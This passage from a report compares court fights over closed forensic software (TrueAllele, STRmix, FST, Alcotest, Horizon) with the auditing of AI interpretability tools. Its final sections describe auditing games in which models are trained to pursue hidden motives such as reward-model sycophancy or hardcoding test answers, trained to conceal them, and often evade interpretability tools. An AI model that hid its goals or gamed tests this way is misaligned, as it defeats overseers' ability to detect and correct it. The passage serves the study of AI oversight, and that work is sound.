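California's Court of Appeal accepted Perlin's side of this argument in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* in 2015. Prosecutors had charged Martell Chubbs with a 1977 murder, relying partly on TrueAllele. The trial judge ordered disclosure of the code and excluded the evidence when Cybergenetics refused. The Court of Appeal reversed, holding that the code was protected as a trade secret and that Chubbs had not shown he needed it.

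Cen, Ismael and Zheng, in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe why the court considered TrueAllele's code unnecessary. The court pointed to patents and articles about the method, and even to the defence declaration's good grasp of it. It also relied on expert testimony and peer-reviewed studies, much of which came from Perlin, who had a financial interest in TrueAllele and was testifying for the prosecution. Cen and her co-authors object that a published method describes a class of programs that can treat the same data differently, and that the defendant needs to know about the one used in the case.

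*State v. Loomis*, decided by Wisconsin's Supreme Court in 2016, concerned a sentencing judge who had seen a score from COMPAS, a closed program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. He argued that he could not challenge the score without knowing how the program calculated it. The court held that he had received due process because he could see the score, check the answers and criminal record used to calculate it, and point to studies of the program's accuracy.

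However, the court required future reports containing a COMPAS score to carry a written warning to judges that the method is proprietary, that scores are based on data about groups, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that the program needs regular adjustment as populations change. Cen and colleagues object that the court recognised these risks but gave defendants no way to find out whether they affected their own scores. A regulator could easily attach a similar warning to an interpretability finding, but readers would still need test results from the population or model in question to know how much to discount the finding.

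In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), a federal appeals court applied the Daubert factors to STRmix. Police had found a pistol in a chest in the house where Daniel Gissantaner, who had a felony conviction, was living. STRmix indicated that he had contributed about 7% of the DNA on it, with a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court reversed. Among other evidence, it cited a study in which STRmix wrongly included people about 1% of the time, mostly with low ratios.

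The trial judge had worried that STRmix's developers co-wrote most of the studies. The appeals court answered that peer review requires the reviewers to be independent, not the authors. This is a reasonable reading of the peer-review factor, but it only partly answers the worry, because reviewers normally check the reported methods and results and seldom rerun the software on samples they chose themselves.

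### Pickett: access before admission

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby and later found two guns and a ski mask. Traditional analysis identified Pickett as the main source of DNA in two samples from the mask, but the samples from the guns were unsuitable for traditional analysis. TrueAllele linked him to one of the guns as well.

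Perlin testified for two days at a Frye hearing. The defence asked for the code and development records before cross-examining him. Cybergenetics offered a supervised, video-recorded inspection. It would allow only handwritten notes and impose an automatic $1 million fine for any breach. Adams said he could not review the code rigorously without running it. Cybergenetics later dropped some conditions, but the two sides could not agree, and the trial judge denied the request.

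In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that ruling. The court held that a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code of novel DNA software, along with test records, bug reports and change logs, under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. To decide whether a defendant has shown this need, a judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, including support from experts, how specific it is, how the court could protect the vendor's property, and anything else particular to the case.

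The New Jersey Appellate Division's main reason was a gap in the validation evidence. In 2016, a council of scientists advising the US president had said that independent evaluators should check both whether the method behind such programs is valid and whether the software implements it correctly. Nobody outside Cybergenetics had checked TrueAllele's implementation. The court also treated computer science as one of the fields whose acceptance mattered, so acceptance by DNA specialists was not enough. It noted that court-ordered reviews of other forensic programs had found faults.

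In a brief in the case, the technology group Upturn pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used on Pickett's samples was newer than every validation study the vendor and the state had cited. A later version might contain new errors. The same problem arises more often with interpretability tools, because developers release new models every few months.

The ruling sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TrueAllele was reliable. Within two weeks, STRmix (2021) responded that some of the briefs had misdescribed its software. In 2023, New Jersey's Supreme Court replaced the Frye test in criminal cases with one modelled on Daubert. In its prosecution of Paul Caneiro, the State of New Jersey argued that the volume of "ground truth testing" of STRmix, meaning tests with known answers, sufficiently answered demands for code review. Prosecutors also complained that most of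 the defence experts had never tried the software.

### Wakefield: admission without the code

New York's highest court ruled the other way on TrueAllele about a year after *Pickett*. The case concerned a man strangled in his apartment with a guitar amplifier cord in 2010. John Wakefield had been seen with the victim that weekend and admitted to three people that he had choked the man. TrueAllele linked Wakefield to DNA on the cord and on the victim's shirt collar and forearm.

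In *People v Wakefield*, Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) held that the trial court was entitled to admit TrueAllele's results. About 25 validation studies supported the program, four of them done independently by laboratories. In two of those four, the state police laboratory made DNA mixtures from up to four known people, and the program distinguished the real contributors from unrelated staff members. A state commission had approved the program, and NIST, the US standards agency, had used it on its reference materials. Perlin had co-written most of the studies. DiFiore called this a legitimate concern but thought the test results and the field's acceptance outweighed it.

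DiFiore wrote that the request for code was about whether the program performed accurately and as intended. She considered this separate from general acceptance, which was all the Frye hearing had to settle. The New Jersey judges had treated correct implementation as part of the Frye question, which largely explains why the two courts reached different results on the same program.

The defence's conduct also mattered. Wakefield's lawyers had filed an affidavit from Ranajit Chakraborty, a former member of the state panel that approved TrueAllele. He said nobody could meaningfully validate the program without the code. But they called no expert at the hearing and introduced no evidence. They asked the prosecution for the code, which it did not have, and never filed a motion showing why they needed it. At trial, their own expert agreed that Wakefield's DNA was on the cord and collar, though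 he thought it might have got there indirectly.

Wakefield also relied on his constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. He argued that the program drew its own inferences and was therefore the real witness. DiFiore replied that source code cannot be cross-examined and that questioning Perlin and the laboratory analyst was enough.

Judge Jenny Rivera disagreed with DiFiore about admitting the program's results but would have upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. By her account, Perlin had conducted or taken part in every study entered into evidence. She thought a court could not find general acceptance when objective outsiders had never been able to examine the code. She also noted Perlin's testimony that the program had gone through 25 version numbers since 1999 and that his team had not tried to preserve earlier ones.

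*Wakefield* did not give closed software a general exemption. New York Appellate Digest (2022) notes that a defendant might still get the code through a protective order, as the concurrence suggested. In 2020, a narrow majority of the New York Court of Appeals, which also decided *Wakefield*, reasoned that a judge should have held a full hearing on another DNA program before admitting its output, according to for-sci-law's *The New York Court of Appeals Returns to Probabilistic Genotyping Software* (2022).

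### Should trade secrets be privileged?

A privilege is a right to withhold relevant evidence. Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts should not recognise a privilege for trade secrets in criminal cases. She identified *Chubbs* as probably the first American appeals decision to recognise one in such a case.

She starts from the purpose of trade-secret law, to stop competitors from taking valuable information. Defendants are rarely competitors, and they want the information to test the evidence against them. Judges can already refuse irrelevant or excessive requests and issue a protective order where a leak is a real risk. A privilege adds little protection beyond this, but it forces defendants to prove that they need something they have not seen. Companies routinely hand over trade secrets to competitors in civil lawsuits, so it would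 be odd to give people facing prison less access.

In his declaration in *Pickett*, Perlin replied for the vendor, Cybergenetics, that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that a leaked trade secret could be sold to them. Cybergenetics had published its method and let outsiders test the software online without buying it. Perlin also argued that reading the code would be a poor way to assess the software. At ten lines an hour, a reviewer would need about eight and a half years to read its 170,000 lines.

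The commercial risk is real, but it is a better argument for a strict protective order than for complete refusal. Perlin's estimate assumes that a reviewer would read every line slowly by hand, but reviewers can run the code and focus on the parts that affect a result. The chance to test the software without buying it is a stronger point because it lets an opponent look for wrong answers directly, although testing may not reveal why they happen or where else they might occur.

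### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already covers an expert who relies on AI to reach an opinion. It may not cover AI output presented without an expert, such as a facial recognition match introduced by an employee who only pressed the button. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*).

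To close this gap, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would cover "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness gave it. The party would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) said the term, taken literally, would include a computer printout. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department considered Rule 702 sufficient and thought the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared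 the rule would encourage this practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

The Committee responded with a new draft in May 2026. The draft refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines and requires advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate.

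The explanatory note attached to the draft is more useful for AI oversight than the rule itself. The note, which Furman reproduces, lists what a judge should usually consider, including whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar to the case, whether its output can be reproduced or audited, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. The judge should also consider whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system, for example through research licences. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that it has not been shown to be reliable. The party offering it can overcome this with an expert's account of how the system was trained and validation studies that show a low error rate. A closed interpretability tool could qualify under these criteria, but a developer's description of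 how it works would seldom be enough.

None of this is law. The Committee decided not to publish the new draft for comment and to consult technical experts first. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

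### Access to evidence in AI lawsuits

The disputes over DNA software have close parallels in current lawsuits about AI. Cen and colleagues find that companies resist disclosure by arguing that the other side has not shown that it needs the evidence, and that producing it would expose secrets, violate users' privacy or cost too much. As a result, claimants cannot justify a request for access without the evidence that access would give them. Many cases settle or end before a court reaches the substance. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof" because private companies end up controlling what anyone can prove about their systems.

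A claimant may lack more than the model's weights. The paper lists seven resources that are usually unequal between the parties: the model, data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI gave the plaintiffs two virtual machines for searching its training data. The plaintiffs had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and results on one of the machines were deleted. Each side blamed the other. Although the newspaper had access to the data, it depended on OpenAI's equipment to search it.

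A company may also play down the system's role. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant wanted records connected with Chinook, software that shows immigration officers a condensed view of each application. The government called it a tool for displaying information, and the court treated that display as immaterial to the refusal. An AI developer could similarly avoid questions about its white-box findings by describing them as background to its behavioural tests, even if the findings had influenced its decision to release a model.

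Cen and her co-authors think that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that wants to protect its code might offer documentation and supervised testing instead. They propose that courts begin by asking whether the claimant could already prove the claim, and whether the company's level of access would be enough to prove it. More access is worth considering only if the first answer is no and the second is yes. The court would then compare the access requested with the minimum needed to reproduce the alleged problem, and treat the request as proportionate if

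benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access / risk of minimum access

Here the benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way, and the risk is the company's possible financial loss. Suppose a program's code would cost $2 million to recreate and its release would put $10 million at risk, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 0.2. If supervised testing would be enough to show the fault, with a benefit of $100,000 and a risk of $200,000, its ratio would be 0.5. The request for code would fail, and the claimant should ask for testing.

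The main difficulty is estimating the figures, because the company knows far more about its risk than anyone else and has a reason to exaggerate it. But the first step would work well in AI audits. If the developer's own researchers could not establish a claim about hidden goals with full access to their model and tools, giving an auditor the same access would not fix the problem.

### How far the comparison goes

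The roles in AI oversight differ from those in a criminal court. In the DNA cases, the state offered closed software as evidence against a person who could go to prison and who had constitutional rights to due process and to confront witnesses. In oversight, a developer usually offers a closed tool's finding in its own favour, and the people at risk from an error are members of the public who take no part in the process. A regulator therefore cannot rely on a defendant's rights to demand access to the tool, but it can borrow the burden of proof in Rule 702, which requires the party offering the evidence to show that it is reliable.

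Regulators may also have powers that defendants lack. Wakefield failed to get the code partly because the prosecution did not have it and had no duty to get it from Cybergenetics. The EU's AI Office can ask the provider directly for an interpretability tool's test results, and it can give the tool's finding little weight if they don't arrive. It also doesn't have to make one final decision before a trial, so it could accept a finding for six months while an outside laboratory tests the tool.

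The DNA cases offer the least guidance on what counts as a correct answer. The New York police laboratory could mix DNA from known people and check whether TrueAllele identified them, because it knew whose DNA was in each mixture. Researchers usually have no such known answer for checking an interpretability finding, and a fault they plant in a model as a substitute may differ from one that arises in ordinary training. This weakens the case for accepting validation studies in place of access, as the courts did in *Chubbs* and *Wakefield*. Those courts had a substantial body of tests, and a regulator should ask whether similar tests exist for the interpretability tool it is assessing.

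Source code would also reveal less about an interpretability tool than about TrueAllele. Programmers wrote TrueAllele's rules, so an expert can in principle read them and find a mistake. The important parts of a sparse autoencoder or probe are numbers learned in training, and the training code may be short and free of errors even if the resulting labels are wrong. An auditor would usually learn more by running the trained tool on fresh cases than by reading its code.

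Courts also have the advantage that a defendant has a strong motive to look for faults in the evidence. When the defence called no expert in *Wakefield*, the judges heard mostly from people who had built or adopted the software. An AI regulator would usually be in that position unless it paid somebody to argue the other side.

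## What did outside tests and code reviews find in forensic software?

Outsiders have occasionally been able to check a closed forensic program by reading its code, testing it on samples with known answers or comparing it with a competing program. They found faults, including some that the makers had not disclosed. Most of these faults changed few results, and no single kind of check would have caught them all.

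### Reading the code

New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which calculates likelihood ratios for mixed DNA samples, as TrueAllele and STRmix do. The office used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017 and refused to let defence experts see the code. The news organisation ProPublica reported that federal judge Valerie Caproni was the first to order the office to hand over the code. The defence experts who read it found a function that nobody had told the courts about.

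FST compared DNA at 15 places on the genome. At each place, the function added up the population frequencies of the markers found in the sample. If the total reached 97% in any of four reference populations, FST silently dropped that place from the calculation. When the total is 98%, for example, almost anyone would fit, so the place usually reveals little. But a suspect who carries one of the rare markers missing from the sample fits badly, and FST would discard this evidence, which favours the suspect.

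The office had added the function in June 2011, shortly after taking FST offline to fix it. The office did not report this to the state commission that had approved the program, and an assistant director later swore that the change did not affect the program's methodology.

Caproni later unsealed the code, as ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* reports. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, then ran FST with the function switched on and off, using the 439 mixtures that the office had made for its own validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of them. In 1,245 comparisons with people whose DNA really was in a mixture, the function changed the reported strength of the evidence (such as "moderate" or "strong") 36 times.

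They also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. They concluded that the function skewed results towards including innocent people, but their table of reported categories is more mixed. FST wrongly included someone in 23 of the 28,000 comparisons with the function on, and in 23 with it off. Turning it on added five false inclusions and removed five others, but nine counted as moderate evidence or stronger with the function on, compared with five with it off. The failure to disclose the change was serious, but the change had little effect on accuracy in these samples.

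Another code review was part of *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a New Jersey Supreme Court case about the Alcotest 7110 breath tester. The device measures alcohol in each breath twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell. Its maker, Draeger, at first refused to disclose the code. Eventually Draeger hired a software firm to read it, and the defendants, 20 people charged with drunk driving, hired another.

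Draeger's own expert found the most important error. If the readings from two breaths were too far apart, the device tested a third, for a total of six readings. The program reserved memory for only four, so it could overwrite one reading during the calculation. If that reading was the lowest, the device reported the next lowest and overstated the driver's blood alcohol. It still printed all six readings correctly, so the court could order the state to recalculate the affected results.

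Neither firm noticed a routine that, when it detected ageing in the fuel cell, raised the cell's reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the two measurements. A Draeger programmer revealed it near the end of his testimony. The court accepted the routine, partly because the device had accurately measured solutions of known strength. But the routine undercut Draeger's claim that the two measurements were independent, a claim that accuracy tests alone could not have checked. An AI developer that cites agreement between two interpretability tools should likewise say whether one tool was adjusted to match the other.

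The defendants' expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors. The court considered most of them matters of style or theory, and found that only the memory error could produce a wrong report. It held that the device was generally reliable but ordered the state to get the error fixed, recalibrate the devices twice a year, lock the software so that only Draeger could change it, print the software version on every report, and give the public specific notice of future changes. It also required Draeger to offer training to defence lawyers.

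The court also rejected a setting that allowed readings to differ by twice as much as the court thought acceptable. In its example, four readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084 averaged 0.086. The court's acceptable range around that average was 0.081 to 0.091, so the 0.080 reading made the result inadmissible. The software was working as intended, so a reviewer looking only for programming errors could have missed the problem.

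In 2013, lawyers for 20 drivers argued that the state had not revised the software as ordered, but the court again upheld the test, according to Insurance Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013). Drivers later challenged the replacement model, the Alcotest 9510. The New Jersey Supreme Court dismissed that litigation in December 2025, according to its *Notice and Order Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*.

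### Testing on known samples

Error-free code can still implement a method that works badly on some samples. In 2016, PCAST, the presidential science council cited in *Pickett*, reviewed the published tests of DNA software. It concluded that STRmix and TrueAllele appeared reliable for mixtures of up to three people if the sample was large enough and, in a three-person mixture, the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A mixture split 60%, 35% and 5% would not qualify.

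PCAST found little published evidence outside this range. For mixtures of four people, two TrueAllele papers reported tests of 7 and 17 distinct mixtures, and two STRmix papers reported tests of 2 and 3. A study of an important medical test would typically use hundreds of samples. PCAST thought a laboratory could prepare that many in a few weeks. Developers had run most of the studies themselves, and PCAST knew of no independent group that had compared the programs. It wanted researchers with no stake in the outcome to do more of the testing.

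In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reports that John Buckleton, who co-developed STRmix, agreed that it needed testing on different kinds of mixtures. But Perlin of Cybergenetics argued that testing was unnecessary for TrueAllele because his method could not, mathematically, implicate the wrong person. PCAST was not persuaded. The mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound, but the programs also rely on assumptions about DNA data, such as how often a marker fails to appear, and a wrong assumption can produce a wrong result.

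In a letter to PCAST, Cybergenetics called the proposed limits arbitrary and cited extensive validation. It also argued that the limits would have kept Darryl Pinkins in prison, where he had spent 24 years for a rape he did not commit. Cybergenetics credits a TrueAllele reanalysis of old DNA data with freeing him. Excluding a tool's findings can also harm people, but one correct result is little evidence of how often the tool is wrong.

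Crime laboratories also do their own validation. The science board of Washington, DC's crime laboratory replied in its *SAB Statement in Response to PCAST Report* that the laboratory's internal study of STRmix addressed each of PCAST's concerns. Bright, Richards and colleagues (2018), a group that included developers of the program, combined STRmix validation work from many laboratories. Such studies can greatly extend the tested range, but outsiders need the underlying data to check them. In 2021, a draft NIST review found too little public data for an independent assessment of how reliable DNA-mixture methods are, including the software.

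Tests on known samples have another limitation. A tester knows whose DNA is in a laboratory mixture, but as Matthews and colleagues explain, there is no known correct likelihood ratio to compare with the program's answer. The tester can count how often the program includes the wrong person, but can't look up whether a ratio of one million should have been one thousand. Testing many people helps, because a well-calibrated program should satisfy

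P(LR ≥ *x* | the person did not contribute) ≤ 1/*x*

For example, at most one non-contributor in 1,000 should receive a ratio of 1,000 or more. If ten in 1,000 do, the program overstates the strength of the evidence. A tester needs millions of comparisons to check a claimed ratio of one million this way.

Despite these gaps, PCAST called the programs a major improvement on human judgement. It described an experiment in which 17 DNA examiners assessed a mixture from a real rape case without the background information that the two original experts had. Both original experts had said the suspect could be a contributor, but only one of the 17 agreed, and 12 excluded him. In Texas, laboratories changed how they applied an older statistical method, and one result went from 1 in 1.4 billion to 1 in 36. A court that rejects closed software may rely instead on a less accurate method.

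### Comparing two tools

In October 2011, someone strangled a 12-year-old boy in Potsdam, New York. Prosecutors charged Nick Hillary, who had once lived with the boy and his mother. Scrapings from under the boy's fingernails contained a possible trace of a second person's DNA. The police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary, and TrueAllele's result was inconclusive. Prosecutors then turned to Buckleton and wanted to use his STRmix analysis against Hillary.

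In *The People of the State of New York v. Oral Nicholas Hillary* (2016), a St. Lawrence County Court judge accepted STRmix in general but excluded its result in this case. STRmix needs six settings based on tests at the laboratory that produced the data, and the police laboratory had never done those tests. Buckleton admitted that he had used the next best practice and taken data from other sources. He set one value, the rate at which stray DNA appears in samples, to zero, although a higher value would have helped Hillary. A court later acquitted Hillary.

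The two programs may have disagreed more because of their settings than because of their code. In *STRmix v. Buckleton*, Perlin (2016) argued that Buckleton had ignored peaks in the DNA data below a height of 50 units, and that some of these peaks could not have come from Hillary. He wrote that STRmix would have excluded Hillary at the threshold of 30 used in its published tests. He added that those tests had covered mixtures with DNA ratios of up to 25 to 1 between the two people, whereas STRmix estimated a ratio of about 250 to 1 in this sample.

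Perlin's company sells the competing program, so his account needs checking. Anyone with STRmix and the laboratory's data could check it by running STRmix at both thresholds. If he is right, STRmix's result could point towards or away from a murder suspect depending on a setting its operator chose.

Results also differed widely in a later federal drug case, where TrueAllele gave a likelihood ratio of about one in a million and STRmix gave about one in ten. Cybergenetics says both programs were right and attributes the difference to STRmix using only about 10% of the data. Both results pointed away from the defendant, but a jury could reasonably have treated TrueAllele's as nearly conclusive and STRmix's as weak.

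Comparing two tools can alert an auditor to a problem without revealing which tool is wrong. Anthropic had this difficulty when its two tools disagreed about grader awareness in Mythos Preview. To find out which one is wrong, an auditor would need to run both tools on cases with known answers, using the developer's settings.

### Error logs and reports from users

Some faults are found only because a user reports an odd result. In December 2014, the health department in Queensland, Australia, raised a case with Forensic Science South Australia, whose staff helped develop STRmix. The case exposed a coding error that could affect DNA mixtures from three or four people. The error occurred only in an unusual combination of circumstances, such as an analyst assuming one more contributor than the sample needed. The developers issued a fix within a week and told all their customers.

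STRmix (2016) reports that the South Australian laboratory found 15 affected calculations out of about 17,000. It reissued five statements containing six likelihood ratios. The largest change was a drop from about 13 million to 500,000. A New Zealand laboratory found seven results worth reviewing among about 3,700 and reissued none. STRmix knew of no false inclusions, but its statement gives no figures for Queensland, where the error had come up. Another laboratory had found an earlier, smaller error by repeating the program's calculations by hand.

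STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, updated in 2024, lists 15 coding faults that affected likelihood ratios over the life of the program. Most had small effects. STRmix acknowledges that its original validation did not specifically test the circumstances that triggered the Queensland error.

Another fault was in how the program set the starting number for its random choices. It multiplied the day, hour, minute and second, so the result was always zero between midnight and 1 am. An analyst who ran a sample twice in that hour to see whether the results agreed would have used the same random choices both times, which would have made the agreement misleading. A test of accuracy would probably not have revealed the fault.

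The developers also fixed a fault that arose when the program counted past about 2.15 billion, then accidentally reintroduced it while making the code faster. The fault usually produced an error message, but in rare cases it could wrongly exclude someone whose DNA was in the sample. A customer who had tested the fixed version could still have received a faulty one later.

Publishing a list of a program's faults lets users check their old cases and gives outsiders specific faults to test for. It also makes the program look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, although a long list of small faults can be a sign that people are looking for them.

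Hidden error records can contribute to wrongful convictions, as they did in the UK Post Office's Horizon scandal. The Post Office began using Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When the system showed money missing, the Post Office often blamed the people who ran the branches, and courts convicted more than 900 of them in cases that relied on its data. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, which the Post Office resisted disclosing when branch operators sued. The High Court ruled in 2019 that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

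The law made these cases harder to defend. Prosecutors who relied on computer records once had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and English courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Branch operators therefore had to raise doubts about a system whose error log they could not see. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption.

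If a regulator accepted interpretability findings unless someone proved the tool faulty, it would create a similar problem. The developer would hold most of the evidence of faults, including failed tests and corrected labels, and would have little reason to look for more.

### Which check catches which fault

Several of these faults could have been found earlier by a different check from the one that eventually revealed them.

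| Fault | How it came to light | What else could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| FST dropped data | Defence experts read the code | Rerunning the validation samples after the 2011 change |
| Alcotest could report the wrong reading after a third breath | Draeger's expert read the code | A test with six readings where the overwritten one was lowest |
| Alcotest adjusted one measurement using the other | A programmer testified about it | Disclosure of the full calculation |
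| STRmix miscalculated some mixtures of three or four people | A user reported a case | Known mixtures analysed with one contributor too many |
| STRmix settings in the Hillary case lacked support from laboratory tests | A court hearing | Comparing the settings with the laboratory's validation records |
| Horizon created false shortfalls | A lawsuit forced disclosure | Earlier access to the error log |

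Tests on known samples could have caught many of these faults, but only if someone had chosen the right samples and repeated the tests after each change. The FST office already had 439 suitable mixtures. If it had compared results before and after adding the function, it would have seen changes in many of them. Reading the code was most useful for suggesting what to test. It revealed that FST could drop data, but Matthews and colleagues had to run the program to learn how often it did and how much that mattered.

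They also had to write their own scripts because FST had no built-in way to run large batches of samples. An auditor who may use an interpretability tool only through its user interface, one transcript at a time, would have the same problem. To measure an error rate, the auditor needs permission to run thousands of cases automatically and to publish the results.

In interpretability tools, the code around the trained network deserves particular attention because it determines which transcripts the tool analyses, which activations it reads and how strong a signal must be before anyone sees it. A filter that silently discarded weak signals of deception could do as much damage as a badly trained probe, and tests on the probe alone would miss it. Auditors should therefore test the whole process from transcript to reported finding, and ask for a log of every change since the last test.

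## How accurate are interpretability tools when the right answer is known?

Interpretability tools are harder to test than DNA software because there is usually no known answer to check their findings against. Training sets a large language model's weights automatically, and nobody decides in advance what its internal numbers will mean.

To test interpretability tools against a known answer, researchers run auditing games, in which they plant a hidden objective, secret or fault in a model and ask investigators who do not know what it is to find it. Interpretability tools have helped in some of these games, but clever prompting has often worked better. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic uses in its system cards, can reveal things that a model does not write, but their output also contains many false statements.

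### Models with planted faults

Anthropic's best-known auditing game, from 2025, used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, researchers planted the motive by first training the model on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because a preference for chocolate was one of the listed biases.

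*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human investigators found the motive. But success in these early audits depended on access to the training data, where an investigator could come across the fictional study. In later experiments, AI investigators succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data left out the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the successful SAE was mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

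They therefore repeated the game in 2026 with an NLA and an SAE trained only on general data. The investigator was an AI agent, and it won if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, reports that agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time without seeing the training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

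This is a clear improvement, but an agent with the NLA still missed the motive in at least 85% of audits, so an audit that found nothing would offer little reassurance. The researchers trained the NLA on activations from just before the middle of the network because earlier work had found signs of the motive there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would lack that advantage. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the link to reward models. When agents could search the documents containing the fictional study, they often found it almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them further.

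A test of one model with one motive is also small. AuditBench contains 56 models built from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into four models, two using example conversations and two using documents describing the behaviour. They then trained all the models not to confess, using tougher training for one model in each pair.

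Sheshadri and colleagues measured how much each additional tool helped an AI agent identify a model's hidden behaviour. The agent could always question the model in chat. It had 16 runs per model and made ten guesses in each, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A white-box tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
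| A helper that chooses the opening words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that makes the model continue raw text | 58.0% |

The three best tools use only prompts, with a second model generating many varied ones. White-box tools helped mainly with the easier targets. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the tougher training, they made the agent slightly less successful than chat alone. Steering towards honesty hurt the agent's results because the steered models often produced false confessions, which the agent then investigated.

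The agent sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. An SAE surfaced features about competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have caught it, so these scores depend on both the tool and the agent using it.

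AuditBench also provides little evidence about false alarms. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A regulator would need to know how often the same agent reports a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, which requires testing it on such models.

### From planted faults to natural behaviour

Planted faults may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a fault that emerges in ordinary training may be more spread out. However, training a model not to confess makes its planted faults harder to find, and many models with natural faults have had no such training. A 58% success rate on AuditBench could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic for a commercial model.

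In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by studying behaviour that nobody had planted. They ran models mostly on real users' prompts, looked for unexpected responses, and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. With the function's parameters named "a" and "b" instead of "max" and "min", it made the error in only one of 30.

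Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on questions with known answers. They gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three tools made the agents' predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. This held for both models they studied and for agents from three developers, even after Claude Fable 5 had spent a night trying to improve how the agents used each tool.

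The tools influenced the agents, but their helpful outputs were offset by others that misled the agents or left out important information. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's text explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

The tools may still be useful for finding concealed motives despite this result. The causes in this study were in the prompt, where a capable reader could often spot them, and the agents could not use steering or other interventions because those would have come close to running the experiment itself. But the result matters for system cards, where developers use activation readings to explain why a model did something. A reading that mentions deception near a false statement may describe the episode correctly without identifying its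 cause.

Activation oracles have also performed poorly on simpler predictions. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports a score of 0.55 for predicting which of two answers a model was about to give, where guessing would score 0.5.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

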